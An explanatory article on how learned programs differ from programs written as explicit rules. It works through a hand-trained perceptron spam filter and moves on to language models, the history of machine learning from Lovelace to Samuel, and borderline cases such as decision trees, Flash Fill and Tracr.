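# Programs that learn from data and programs written as rules: the difference, and why users find it hard to see

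## One task done twice: with written rules and with examples

A computer program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions themselves. To have a computer work out a payroll, for example, someone broke the job into steps and typed them in. Machine learning is another way to get a program. People collect examples of the task, such as emails someone has already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and run a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the program's answers fit the examples. Speech recognition, image recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT all rely on machine learning.

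A *conventional program* follows explicit rules that people wrote. A *learned program* gets its behaviour from a training procedure run on examples. According to *How Machine Learning Impacts the Undergraduate Computing Curriculum*, a 2018 column on teaching in Communications of the ACM, programmers of traditional software describe how to reach a goal, whereas builders of a machine-learning system describe the goal, and a learning procedure uses examples to find a way to reach it. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, but a spam filter small enough to work out on paper shows the basic difference.

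### The filter as a written rule

Suppose a programmer is getting too many emails that offer free things, and writes this:

```
if the message contains "free":
    move it to the spam folder
otherwise:
    leave it in the inbox
```

The text is *source code*, the form in which people write and read programs. Real source code follows a stricter grammar, and another program translates it into the basic operations that a processor can perform. The first two lines are a *rule*, an instruction of the form "if this, then that". *Execution* is the computer carrying out the instructions. When "free meeting room" arrives, the computer compares its words with "free", finds that the first one matches and moves the message to the spam folder. When "meeting moved" arrives, no word matches, so the computer goes on to the last line and leaves the message in the inbox. Anyone who can read the code can predict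 what will happen to a message and identify the line that causes it.

Here is how the rule does on four messages that a person has already sorted:

| | Message | Correct answer | Verdict of the "free" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | free prize | spam | spam |
| B | free meeting room | not spam | spam (wrong) |
| C | prize inside | spam | not spam (wrong) |
| D | meeting moved | not spam | not spam |

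B is a false alarm, or false positive, and C is a missed spam. The programmer can fix both by changing one word, because all the spam here contains "prize" and none of the other mail does. Rules for real mail need more repairs, because a rule covers only what its author thought of. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *A research-led framework for teaching about models in AI and data science* gives the example of a program with a rule for answering "Hello" with "Hi!". It fails when the user types "Greetings!", because nobody wrote a rule for that word.

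Written rules for catching spam can work well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) described spending about six months writing software that looked for individual signs of spam. Looking only for the word "click" would catch 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. But catching the last few percent was very hard, and as he made the filters stricter, they marked more innocent mail as spam, which for most users is far worse than letting a spam through. He then tried a filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. It counted how often each word occurred in each set and used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. One of the strongest signs of spam was "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, which he had not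 thought of in six months of writing rules.

### The filter as three weights

Graham's filter learned by counting. An even simpler method learns by correcting its own errors, and it can be run on just the four messages above.

The method works on numbers, so each message has to become numbers first. A *feature* is a property of the input that the program can use. This filter has three features: whether the message contains "free", whether it contains "prize" and whether it contains "meeting". Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so "free meeting room" becomes (1, 0, 1). The word "room" has no feature, so the filter treats "free meeting room" and "free meeting" as the same message.

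Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature counts towards a verdict of spam. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of "free" × free) + (weight of "prize" × prize) + (weight of "meeting" × meeting)

If the score is above 0, the verdict is spam. A score of exactly 0 means not spam.

The four sorted messages are the *training data*, the examples from which the program gets its behaviour. *Training* means automatically adjusting the weights to fit these examples. All three weights start at 0. The procedure takes one example at a time, computes its score and compares the verdict with the correct answer. If the verdict is right, the weights stay the same. If the program missed a spam message, the procedure adds the message's features to the weights, and if it raised a false alarm, the procedure subtracts them. It repeats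 the whole list until a full pass produces no errors.

In the order A, B, C, D, the first pass goes like this, with weights and features always in the order "free", "prize", "meeting":

| Message | Features | Weights before | Score | Verdict | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spam | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | not spam (wrong) | (1, 1, 0) |
| B, not spam | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | spam (wrong) | (0, 1, -1) |
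| C, spam | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, -1) | 1 | spam | (0, 1, -1) |
| D, not spam | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, -1) | -1 | not spam | (0, 1, -1) |

On the second pass the scores are 1, -1, 1 and -1, all on the correct side, so training stops with the weights at (0, 1, -1). In the finished filter, "prize" counts towards spam, "meeting" counts against it and "free" makes no difference.

The corrections work because adding a message's own features to the weights always raises that message's score, as Srikumar (2018) shows in the lecture *The Perceptron Algorithm*. For example, A's score rises from 0 to 2. But all the messages share the same weights, and Hardt and Recht (2021) warn in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a correction for one example can introduce errors on others. Here, B had the correct verdict when all weights were 0, but the correction for A raised the weight of "free"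 and turned B into a false alarm. The correction for B then returned that weight to 0.

Training is meant to improve the *objective*, a measure of success that someone has to choose. A natural objective for this filter is the number of errors on the four examples. The filter makes two errors before training (A and C), one after the first correction and none after the second. People also chose the features, sorted the messages, set the dividing line at 0 and wrote the correction procedure, which is itself a conventional program. But nobody wrote that a mention of a meeting should count against spam; the -1 that makes it do so came from message B.

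The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed this procedure, the perceptron, in 1957. Hardt and Recht describe his machine, which used 400 photosensors to read images of 20 by 20 pixels and sorted them into two classes. A theorem from 1962 guarantees that the perceptron makes at most (*R*/*γ*)² errors in total, however many times it goes through the examples. If each example is an arrow whose coordinates are its features, *R* is the length of the longest arrow. The margin, *γ*, is the distance from the dividing surface to the nearest example when the surface is in the best possible position. For the four messages, *R* is √2 and *γ* is 1/√2, so the perceptron can make at most four errors in any order, and in the run above it made two.

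The guarantee holds only if some set of weights fits all the examples. If a second person had sorted another copy of "meeting moved" as spam, no weights could fit both labels, and the corrections would never stop.

A perceptron has also done this job in a working product. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, checks each message with tests that people wrote. Each test has a score, and the scores of the tests that match are added up to give the message's spam score, as O'Reilly's *SpamAssassin Rules* explains. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) described a perceptron that sets the tests' scores. It needed about 15 seconds of processor time, while the earlier method took several hours on high-end machines. The examples were about a million emails that some 15 volunteers had sorted by hand, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*.

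Some of the learned scores look like mistakes, because a test that matches very probable spam can get a lower score than one that matches less probable spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the very probable spam usually matches other tests too, so its total is high enough anyway, and the lower score prevents some false alarms. A person setting the scores one by one would be unlikely to choose the lower score for the stronger test.

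### How the filter depends on its examples

The same training can also run on the four messages in the order C, A, B, D. C scores 0, which counts as not spam, but it is spam, so the weights become (0, 1, 0). A then scores 1 and is correctly classified as spam. B and D both score 0 and are correctly classified as not spam. Training stops with these weights, after a single correction.

This program differs from the first, though both get all four examples right. They disagree on "prize at the meeting". The first filter scores it 1 - 1 = 0, which means not spam, and the second scores it 1, which means spam. No example contains both "prize" and "meeting", so the examples don't show which verdict is correct.

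The second filter's weights also depend on how the training procedure treats a score of 0. B and D score exactly 0, and pass only because 0 counts as not spam. Srikumar's version of the procedure treats a score of 0 as an error whichever answer is correct, and Hardt and Recht's version adjusts the weights even when the answer is correct but the score is close to 0. With either version, training would have continued past (0, 1, 0).

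The first filter, with weights (0, 1, -1), now gets one more example, "free pills", which is spam. There is no feature for "pills", so the message is represented as (1, 0, 0). It scores 0, a missed spam, and the correction changes the weights to (1, 1, -1). The filter now classifies all five examples correctly. The message "free prize at the meeting" is not among the examples. Before the correction it scored 0 + 1 - 1 = 0, not spam, and afterwards it scores 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, spam. Its classification changed because of an example that mentions neither a prize nor a meeting, and no one edited a rule. If the programmer of the conventional filter had added the line "if the message contains 'pills', move it to the spam folder", only messages containing "pills" would have changed folders.

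With three yes-or-no features there are only eight kinds of message, so it is possible to write out everything these filters do:

| Feature words in the message | (0, 1, -1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| free | not spam | not spam | spam |
| prize | spam | spam | spam |
| meeting | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| free, prize | spam | spam | spam |
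| free, meeting | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| prize, meeting | not spam | spam | not spam |
| free, prize, meeting | not spam | spam | spam |

With the weights (0, 1, 0) in the middle column, the learned filter flags a message exactly when it contains "prize". The programmer could have written the same rule by hand after looking at the four messages, and the two would give the same verdict on every possible message. But the learned filter got this behaviour from training, and more training can change it, whereas the written rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it. If we give the learned filter "free pills" and continue training, three more corrections change its weights to (1, 1, -1), the same weights that the first filter reached.

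### Neural networks and language models

No choice of the three weights will flag messages that contain only one of the words "free" and "prize" but let through messages that contain both. For each word to score above 0 alone, both weights must be positive, so their sum is positive too. More examples would not help, because no setting of the weights produces the right filter.

A *neural network* avoids this problem by connecting many units, each of which computes a weighted sum, much as the filter does, and then applies a simple function to the result. The units are usually arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the features for the next. One unit could respond to "free", another to "prize", and a third to both together, and a later unit could combine their outputs. Training sets the weights that produce these intermediate features, so nobody has to pick them by hand. The perceptron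 is the smallest neural network, with just one unit.

Adding or subtracting features is too crude a correction for a network with many layers. Training instead uses a penalty that shrinks smoothly as the answers improve. For every weight, the procedure calculates how the penalty would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty:

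new weight = old weight - (step size × slope of the penalty)

It repeats this for each example or batch of examples. Hardt and Recht show that, with a suitable penalty, the perceptron's corrections are a special case of the same method, which they call the workhorse of modern machine learning.

A *language model* is a learned program, today almost always a large neural network, trained on text. Lin (2026) sets out the stages in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The objective compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Nobody has to label the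 text by hand at this stage, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Training can therefore use a great deal of text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* reports that the datasets behind the company's systems, including ChatGPT, contain trillions of tokens.

To turn a model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant, companies train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which responses are better. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter. The product around the model does contain conventional code, along with a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the company places before the conversation and that the user usually doesn't see.

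The source code that people write for such a program can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a GPT, the kind of language model that gave ChatGPT its name, in 200 lines of Python code. The lines specify how to turn text into tokens, how the network calculates and how to correct its weights. They contain no rules of grammar and no facts. Running the same code on a different set of documents produces a different model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* similarly describes the company's models as large sets of numbers with code that interprets and uses them.

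The order of the examples still matters at this scale. In a language model the starting weights matter too, since they are random numbers rather than zeros. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same collection of text but differed in their starting weights and in how the training code shuffled and packed the documents. Within each size, overall accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent, but the individual answers agreed much less. By the end of training, agreement between pairs of runs was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from chance. So two models can have nearly the same accuracy while giving different answers to many of the questions, much as the filters (0, 1, -1) and (0, 1, 0) both classify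 the four messages correctly but give different results for prizes at meetings.

*PolyPythias* varied both sources of chance, the starting weights and the order of the data, at the same time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied them separately, with five runs of each kind, in a model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final penalty was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, so the two caused about the same amount of variation.

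These models are small by current standards, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of such sibling models differ during training. The predictions first become more alike, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again. This last phase is faster in larger models and never happens in the smaller ones. Predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the" converge sooner and more reliably than those for rare words and words that carry content.

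### Training and use

The weights change only during training. To sort a new message, the first filter multiplies, adds and compares the result with 0, and its weights stay at (0, 1, -1) however many messages it sorts. If it flags a legitimate email, the error doesn't affect later verdicts unless someone records the correct answer and runs the training again.

Lin describes the same arrangement for language models. Training takes place beforehand, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use the product. This is easy to miss because a chatbot can refer back to a name the user mentioned ten minutes earlier. It can do this because the product includes the earlier conversation in the input for each new reply. Some products also store notes or documents outside the model and insert them into later conversations, so a detail from last month can come up again without any change to the weights.

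A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on two occasions with no change in its weights. The model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and the product usually picks the token partly at random. Changing what the product feeds into the model can make a larger difference. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts, on which the language model GPT-4 was 32.6% to 49.0% more accurate when the system looked up relevant material and put it before the question than without it.

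OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on conversations, where users allow it. What people type today may therefore still affect the weights of a later version of the model, though not the version that is answering.

Some learned programs keep training while in use. Graham wanted every email program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Each deleted message would be added to the examples of its kind, so the probabilities would be based on each user's own mail. When spammers misspelled a word to get past the filter, the misspelling would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the word itself.

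## What separates a learned program from a conventional one

The learned spam filter with the weights (0, 1, 0) and a written rule that flags "prize" can't be told apart by looking at the spam folder, so the difference between them must be in how they were made.

A behaviour is *conventional* if somebody wrote out the rule that produces it, and *learned* if it comes from training, which fits weights to examples or to a measure of success. The distinction doesn't depend on how well the program works or whether anyone can understand it. It applies to each behaviour separately. In a chatbot, for example, people wrote the code that displays the reply, while training produced the weights used to choose the words.

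The practical reason for training a program on examples is that people can often do a task without being able to say how. Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues (2021) note in *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education* that, for large classes of problems, collecting enough data has turned out to be much easier than working out the rules. The idea of learning from examples is much older than the computers that made it useful.

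### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G she warned readers against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

That is a fair description of a conventional program, and the same note contains one. It sets out, operation by operation, how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many mathematical formulas. Twenty-five operation cards would be enough to compute any number in the sequence. Lovelace had to know every step of the method, though not the later numbers it would produce.

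In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's sentence as an objection to the idea of a thinking machine. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that a machine could learn, which is different from having evidence that it couldn't. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns. Learning may therefore be one of the things we know how to order a machine to do.

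Turing argued for learning partly by calculating how long it would take to write, by hand, a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly a billion digits, about the most storage he expected such a program to need. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it.

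Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

He also addressed an apparent paradox: learning changes a machine's rules, yet those rules are supposed to describe completely how the machine will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules never change. Learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the spam filter, the correction procedure and the formula for the score are like the constitution, and the three weights are like ordinary laws passed under it.

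In practice, Turing had taught only one "child machine" a few things, and he thought his method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) gives a much better example. It describes a program for an IBM computer that chose its moves by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum, like the spam filter's. Its features, which Samuel called terms, were properties of the board, such as how many kings stood in the centre and how far the ordinary pieces had advanced. Apart from the count of pieces, Samuel supplied 38 terms. The program used 16 at a time and regularly replaced the ones that seemed to matter least.

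The program learned without anyone labelling positions as good or bad. It scored a position, played on, and then scored the new position by looking ahead. The later score drew on more of the game, so a gap between the two suggested that the earlier score was wrong. The program changed its weights to reduce such gaps, but did so indirectly, by recording how often the sign of each term agreed with the direction of the error.

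For much of its training, the program played against itself. One side, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, and the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. In the first series of tests, Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero in case the search for better weights had got stuck.

In a second series of 42 games, the program made 1,039 sets of adjustments to its weights. After 13 or 14 games, many of the weights changed sign, because their starting signs had been wrong. By the end, the program itself had set the weight for kings in the centre to +65,536 and the weight for advanced pieces to -256. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for the program to play better than the person who wrote it.

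Training did not change the weight given to having more pieces than the opponent. If Samuel had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, aiming to lose its pieces, and training could only have made it better at that. He described this sign as one of the instructions that define the task. Samuel therefore specified the program's aim, and training determined how much a king in the centre was worth toward that aim.

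*Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021) quotes a 1962 essay in which Samuel described the general idea. He wrote that a machine would learn from its experience if its program had an automatic way of testing how well the current "weight assignment" performed and a mechanism for altering it to maximise performance.

### "Without being explicitly programmed"

The definition most often credited to Samuel describes machine learning as research into making computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". The notes to Samuel's paper on the website Fermat's Library quote it as his and date it to 1959. But the phrase isn't in the paper, as the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* also points out. The closest remark, in the introduction, is that programming computers to learn from experience should "eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort".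 The computer scientist John Koza was more careful in a tutorial, where he asked how computers can learn to solve problems without explicit programming and marked the question as "attributed to" Samuel.

Samuel's wording is more accurate because it includes the words "much of". His program needed about 1,100 instructions to play checkers and another 650 for the kind of learning described above. People wrote all of those instructions, but they did not program the weights.

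Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) does use language close to the famous phrase. It treats learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and counts a program as learned if it came about by any other means. This also defines a learned program by its origin, but only by ruling one origin out. Valiant's main contribution was a mathematical standard for success. Roughly, a learning procedure has to arrive, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps, at a program that is rarely wrong about new examples from the same source, not just about the examples used in training.

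Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) says that a program learns from experience *E*, with respect to tasks *T* and a performance measure *P*, if its performance at *T*, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. For the spam filter, *T* is sorting mail, *P* is the share of messages it sorts correctly, and *E* is the set of already sorted messages.

Mitchell's definition of learning covers more than changes to weights. He accepted that a database would qualify, since it answers queries better after people add records to it. So would another version of Samuel's program, which stored some 53,000 board positions with their scores and looked them up in later games. That version became a better-than-average novice while its scoring formula stayed the same. A spam filter whose weights no longer change has stopped learning in Mitchell's sense, but it is still a learned program under the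 definition by origin, because a learning process produced it.

### "It only does what it was told"

Lovelace's sentence suggests an objection to the distinction, and Samuel himself made it. He wrote in Science in 1960 (abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*) that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel had already built a program that could outplay him, so he can't have overlooked the possibility of learning.

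Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. People wrote every instruction in the training program.
2. A computer only carries out the instructions it has.
3. The instructions and the examples, together with the order of the examples and any random numbers, fix the weights. The weights then fix what the finished program does with any input.
4. Therefore, people specified what the finished program does.

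The first three statements are true, leaving aside hardware faults. The fourth doesn't follow, because it uses "specified" in a different sense. People specified the training procedure by writing it down. To specify the behaviour in the same sense, they would have had to write down what the program should do with different inputs, and nobody did. The premises do show that the code and the examples *determine* the behaviour. Similarly, someone who shuffles a pack of cards determines their order without specifying it or even knowing it.

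Someone can supply a learned program's code and examples without specifying its behaviour. In the spam filter, merely reordering the four messages changed the verdict on "prize at the meeting", but whoever typed the list did not specify a verdict on prizes at meetings just by putting message C first.

A defender of the argument can reply that conventional programs also do things their programmers never thought of. Lovelace's cards would have produced Bernoulli numbers she had never seen. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

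This reply is correct, so surprise can't be what distinguishes a learned program. But the two kinds of program still differ. Lovelace's steps compute Bernoulli numbers, and anyone who doubts a result can check each step against the mathematics. The spam filter's correction procedure contains nothing about prizes or meetings, and with other features and examples, the same few lines could learn to sort photographs. Its author wrote a method for fitting weights to examples, and how the finished program treats a message about a prize depends on those examples.

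Much of the argument is still correct. People choose the objective, as Samuel did with the sign of the piece advantage, and they often choose the features. Whoever marked message C as spam specified the right answer for C, so labelled examples partly specify the program's behaviour. For the filter, they specify the answers for four messages and no others. The argument is also right that there is nothing magical in the result, since the code and data explain it completely. Although the argument's last step fails, the people who chose the objective and the examples may still have to answer for what they built.

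### Fitting a rule and following one

If the filter with the weights (0, 1, 0) flags every message that contains "prize" and no others, its behaviour fits the rule "flag messages that contain 'prize'", but that doesn't show that the rule guides it. The philosopher W. V. Quine drew this distinction in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). Behaviour *fits* a rule whenever the rule describes it truly. A rule *guides* behaviour only if the person knows the rule and it helps to cause what they do. A falling stone's motion fits the law of gravity but isn't guided by it, because the stone doesn't know the law.

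Quine was thinking of grammar. Two different sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences, and then everything a speaker says fits both. The sentences alone can't show which set guides the speaker, or whether either does.

Turing had made a similar distinction twenty years earlier, between "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, which people can be conscious of and act on, and "laws of behaviour", such as a man squeaking if you pinch him. We can easily believe that people lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but showing that no complete laws of behaviour apply to them is much harder, because we can never say that we have searched long enough.

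Quine's test needs adjusting for programs, since it would be odd to ask whether a spam filter knows its rule and can state it. A reasonable substitute is that a rule guides a program if the program contains the rule as an instruction and the computer produces the output by carrying it out. By this test, the "prize" rule guides the conventional filter. The learned filter is guided by instructions to multiply, add and compare with 0, and the "prize" rule only fits its output.

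For this filter, a weight of 1 for "prize" and 0 for everything else is arguably the rule in another notation. Even the weights (0, 1, -1) translate into a short rule, "flag messages that contain 'prize' but not 'meeting'". Translation gets much harder as the number of weights grows. According to Communications of the ACM, it isn't clear to a human what role each of the millions of weights in a typical modern model plays, and the model no longer reflects the concepts people use to describe the problem.

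The difference matters most for inputs that nobody has tried. A rule that guides a program applies to strange and familiar inputs alike, but the next output may contradict a rule that merely fits the outputs seen so far. For example, two rules can fit all four training messages and still give different outputs for "prize at the meeting".

### What a network learned about English verbs

The best-known dispute over fitting a rule versus following one concerns the past tense. Most English verbs add "-ed", but many of the most common ones are irregular. Children often say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and eventually settle on "went". The usual explanation for "goed" was that the child had learned the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely.

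David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They built a network that connected each of 460 input units to each of 460 output units, giving 211,600 weights. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. The sounds of a verb's stem switched on a pattern of input units, and the network had to produce the pattern for the verb's past tense. They trained it with the perceptron procedure, the same kind of correction that set the spam filter's weights, although their units switched on with a certain probability instead of at a fixed threshold.

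Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and made another 190 passes through all 420. Soon afterwards, the network began to add regular endings to irregular verbs it had previously got right. With more training it recovered, much as children do. On 86 verbs that were not in its training, it got about 92% of the sound features right for regular verbs and 84% for irregular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a mechanism can behave as if it followed a rule without containing any explicit statement of that rule. In Quine's terms, the rule "add -ed" would fit the network's behaviour without guiding it.

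In their reply, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker and Alan Prince traced the "goed" stage to the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first list and 80% of the second, so the network suddenly received many more "-ed" forms just before it started making the errors. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in children's vocabulary at the age when children start making these errors.

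Pinker and Prince also looked at the words the network produced, rather than the share of features it got right. For "mail" it produced "membled", and for "jump" and "pump" it produced no output strong enough to count. A child who knows the rule can add "-ed" to any verb, however unusual it sounds. Because the network received only sounds, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". They added that the same design could easily learn to form the past tense by reversing the order of the sounds in a word, which no human language does.

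These criticisms are strong against this particular network but weaker against networks in general, since a different way of representing words, or more layers, might remove several of the faults. They still show that "add -ed" was only a rough description of what the network did. It described the network well on the verbs it was trained on and less well on new ones, whereas a conventional program with that rule and a list of exceptions would never have produced "membled".

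The two sides were arguing about what goes on in children's heads, which doesn't affect how the network should be classified. Rumelhart and McClelland chose the verbs, the sound features and the correction procedure, but wrote no rule about "-ed". Even if a better network's weights carried out the rule exactly for every verb in the language, it would still be a learned program, because the rule would have come from training.

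## Cases that test the line

To classify a program, it helps to ask whether a person wrote out its behaviour, whether the program stores that behaviour as readable rules, and what someone would edit to change it. The past-tense network clearly learned from data, because nobody wrote out its behaviour, its weights don't read as rules, and changing what it does means training it again. The programmer's "free" rule was just as clearly written by hand. The answers are mixed for other programs, and these cases show how much depends on a program's origin and how much on its form.

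### Rules from interviews and a line from data

An *expert system* is a program that applies knowledge collected from specialists. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of early systems for medical diagnosis, whose developers encoded what a range of doctors knew so that the system could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Suppose an engineer interviews a doctor and writes down two rules:

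```
if the patient has a fever and a cough:
    suspect a chest infection
if a chest infection is suspected and the patient is short of breath:
    recommend an X-ray
```

Another part of the program, the *inference engine*, looks for rules that match the known facts, adds their conclusions to the facts and looks again. For a patient with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath, it first concludes that there may be a chest infection, which makes the X-ray rule match too. Neither rule mentions all three symptoms, and with hundreds of rules the engine can reach conclusions that surprise the doctor and the engineer. But people wrote every step, as Lovelace did for the Bernoulli numbers, so this is a conventional program. The doctor may have learned from thousands of patients, but that happened before the program existed. If the advice is wrong, the engineer changes a rule.

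A straight line fitted in a spreadsheet is simpler than the expert system, yet it falls on the other side. Say a shop has timed three deliveries: 1 kilometre took 12 minutes, 2 kilometres took 14 and 3 kilometres took 22. The spreadsheet finds the line with the smallest total of squared errors:

minutes = 6 + 5 × kilometres

The line predicts 11, 16 and 21 minutes, so its errors are 1, -2 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, the lowest total possible for a straight line. A procedure, not a person, set the figure of five minutes per kilometre to improve an objective. That makes the line a learned program with two weights, even if few people would call it one. If the longest delivery had taken 28 minutes instead of 22, the formula would have been 2 + 8 × kilometres.

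An experienced driver might type 6 + 5 × kilometres into the same cell without using any data. The formula would then be conventional, though nothing in the cell would show it. Someone could also fit the line and then change the 5 to a 4 by hand, so that one number came from the data and the other from a person.

### Training that produces readable rules

A *decision tree* is a series of questions that leads to a verdict. A person can write one by hand, or a procedure can *induce* one from examples. A simple procedure tries each feature, keeps the one that sorts the examples with the fewest errors, and repeats within each resulting group until no errors remain.

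On the four sorted messages from the spam filter, "prize" and "meeting" both separate the spam from the rest perfectly, so the procedure needs some way to break ties. If it takes whichever feature comes first in the list, it produces this:

```
if the message contains "prize":
    move it to the spam folder
otherwise:
    leave it in the inbox
```

That is exactly what the programmer's rule says after its one-word repair. But if "free pills" joins the examples as spam, "prize" no longer catches all the spam, while "meeting" still sorts all five messages correctly. The procedure now produces a different program:

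```
if the message contains "meeting":
    leave it in the inbox
otherwise:
    move it to the spam folder
```

Anyone who reads this tree can see that it sends every message that doesn't mention a meeting to the spam folder, including "see you tomorrow". Adding one example produced an entirely different program. Someone could correct the tree by hand, but running the procedure on the examples again would erase the correction.

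The tree has no weights, so the definition of training has to be slightly broader than adjusting weights. A program is learned if an automatic procedure selected its behaviour because that behaviour fitted the examples, whether by adjusting numbers or assembling text.

With Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, the user types one or two results next to a column of data, and Excel fills in the rest. The method goes back to *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011). Gulwani had studied Excel help forums and found that people asking for programs mostly gave examples. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of mixed text. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", but it failed on a line with no bracket. The second took the characters around the first hyphen, but it failed on a line containing the name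 "GEDA-MARY". The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and that satisfied the user.

Gulwani's software does the expert's job by searching a small programming language for programs that fit the user's examples and ranking the ones it finds. For instance, to get "15Z" from "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z", one of its programs takes everything from the first number to the end of the text. The same program gets "3.6 OZ" from "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ". It would fail on "7 UP 12 OZ", where the first number is part of the name, and the user would then add that line as another example. Gulwani reported that the software usually needed one to four rounds of examples and took less than a tenth of a second per round.

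The expert and the software could produce the same program from the same examples, yet under the definition by origin, the expert's version would be conventional and the software's version learned. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run the program once, but it does when somebody asks why the program is the way it is. Gulwani noted that the expert could have required digits instead of any characters, or even required every number to start with 865, and the results on that user's spreadsheet might have been the same. An expert can choose among such programs by knowing what phone numbers look like. The software has only the examples and its ranking, though the people who wrote the ranking put some of their own expectations into it.

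### Written rules stored as weights

Tracr does the reverse of Flash Fill, starting with written rules and ending with a neural network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe it as a compiler, a program that translates other programs from one form into another. It takes a program written in RASP, a small, readable language, and calculates weights for a *transformer*, the network design behind most language models.

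One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network carries 14 numbers for each position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current letter is "x", and one holds the answer. One layer sets the marker for "x", and a later layer averages the markers up to the current position. The design also requires two more layers, which do nothing.

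Tracr compiles a program written in RASP into the weights of a neural network. Training plays no part, so the network is a conventional program, even though its file would look like any other network's to someone who opened it. Lindner and colleagues point out that training could in principle arrive at weights like these. They built Tracr partly so that researchers could test tools for explaining networks on one whose correct explanation they already know. Anyone who wants to change the network's behaviour edits the RASP program and compiles it again.

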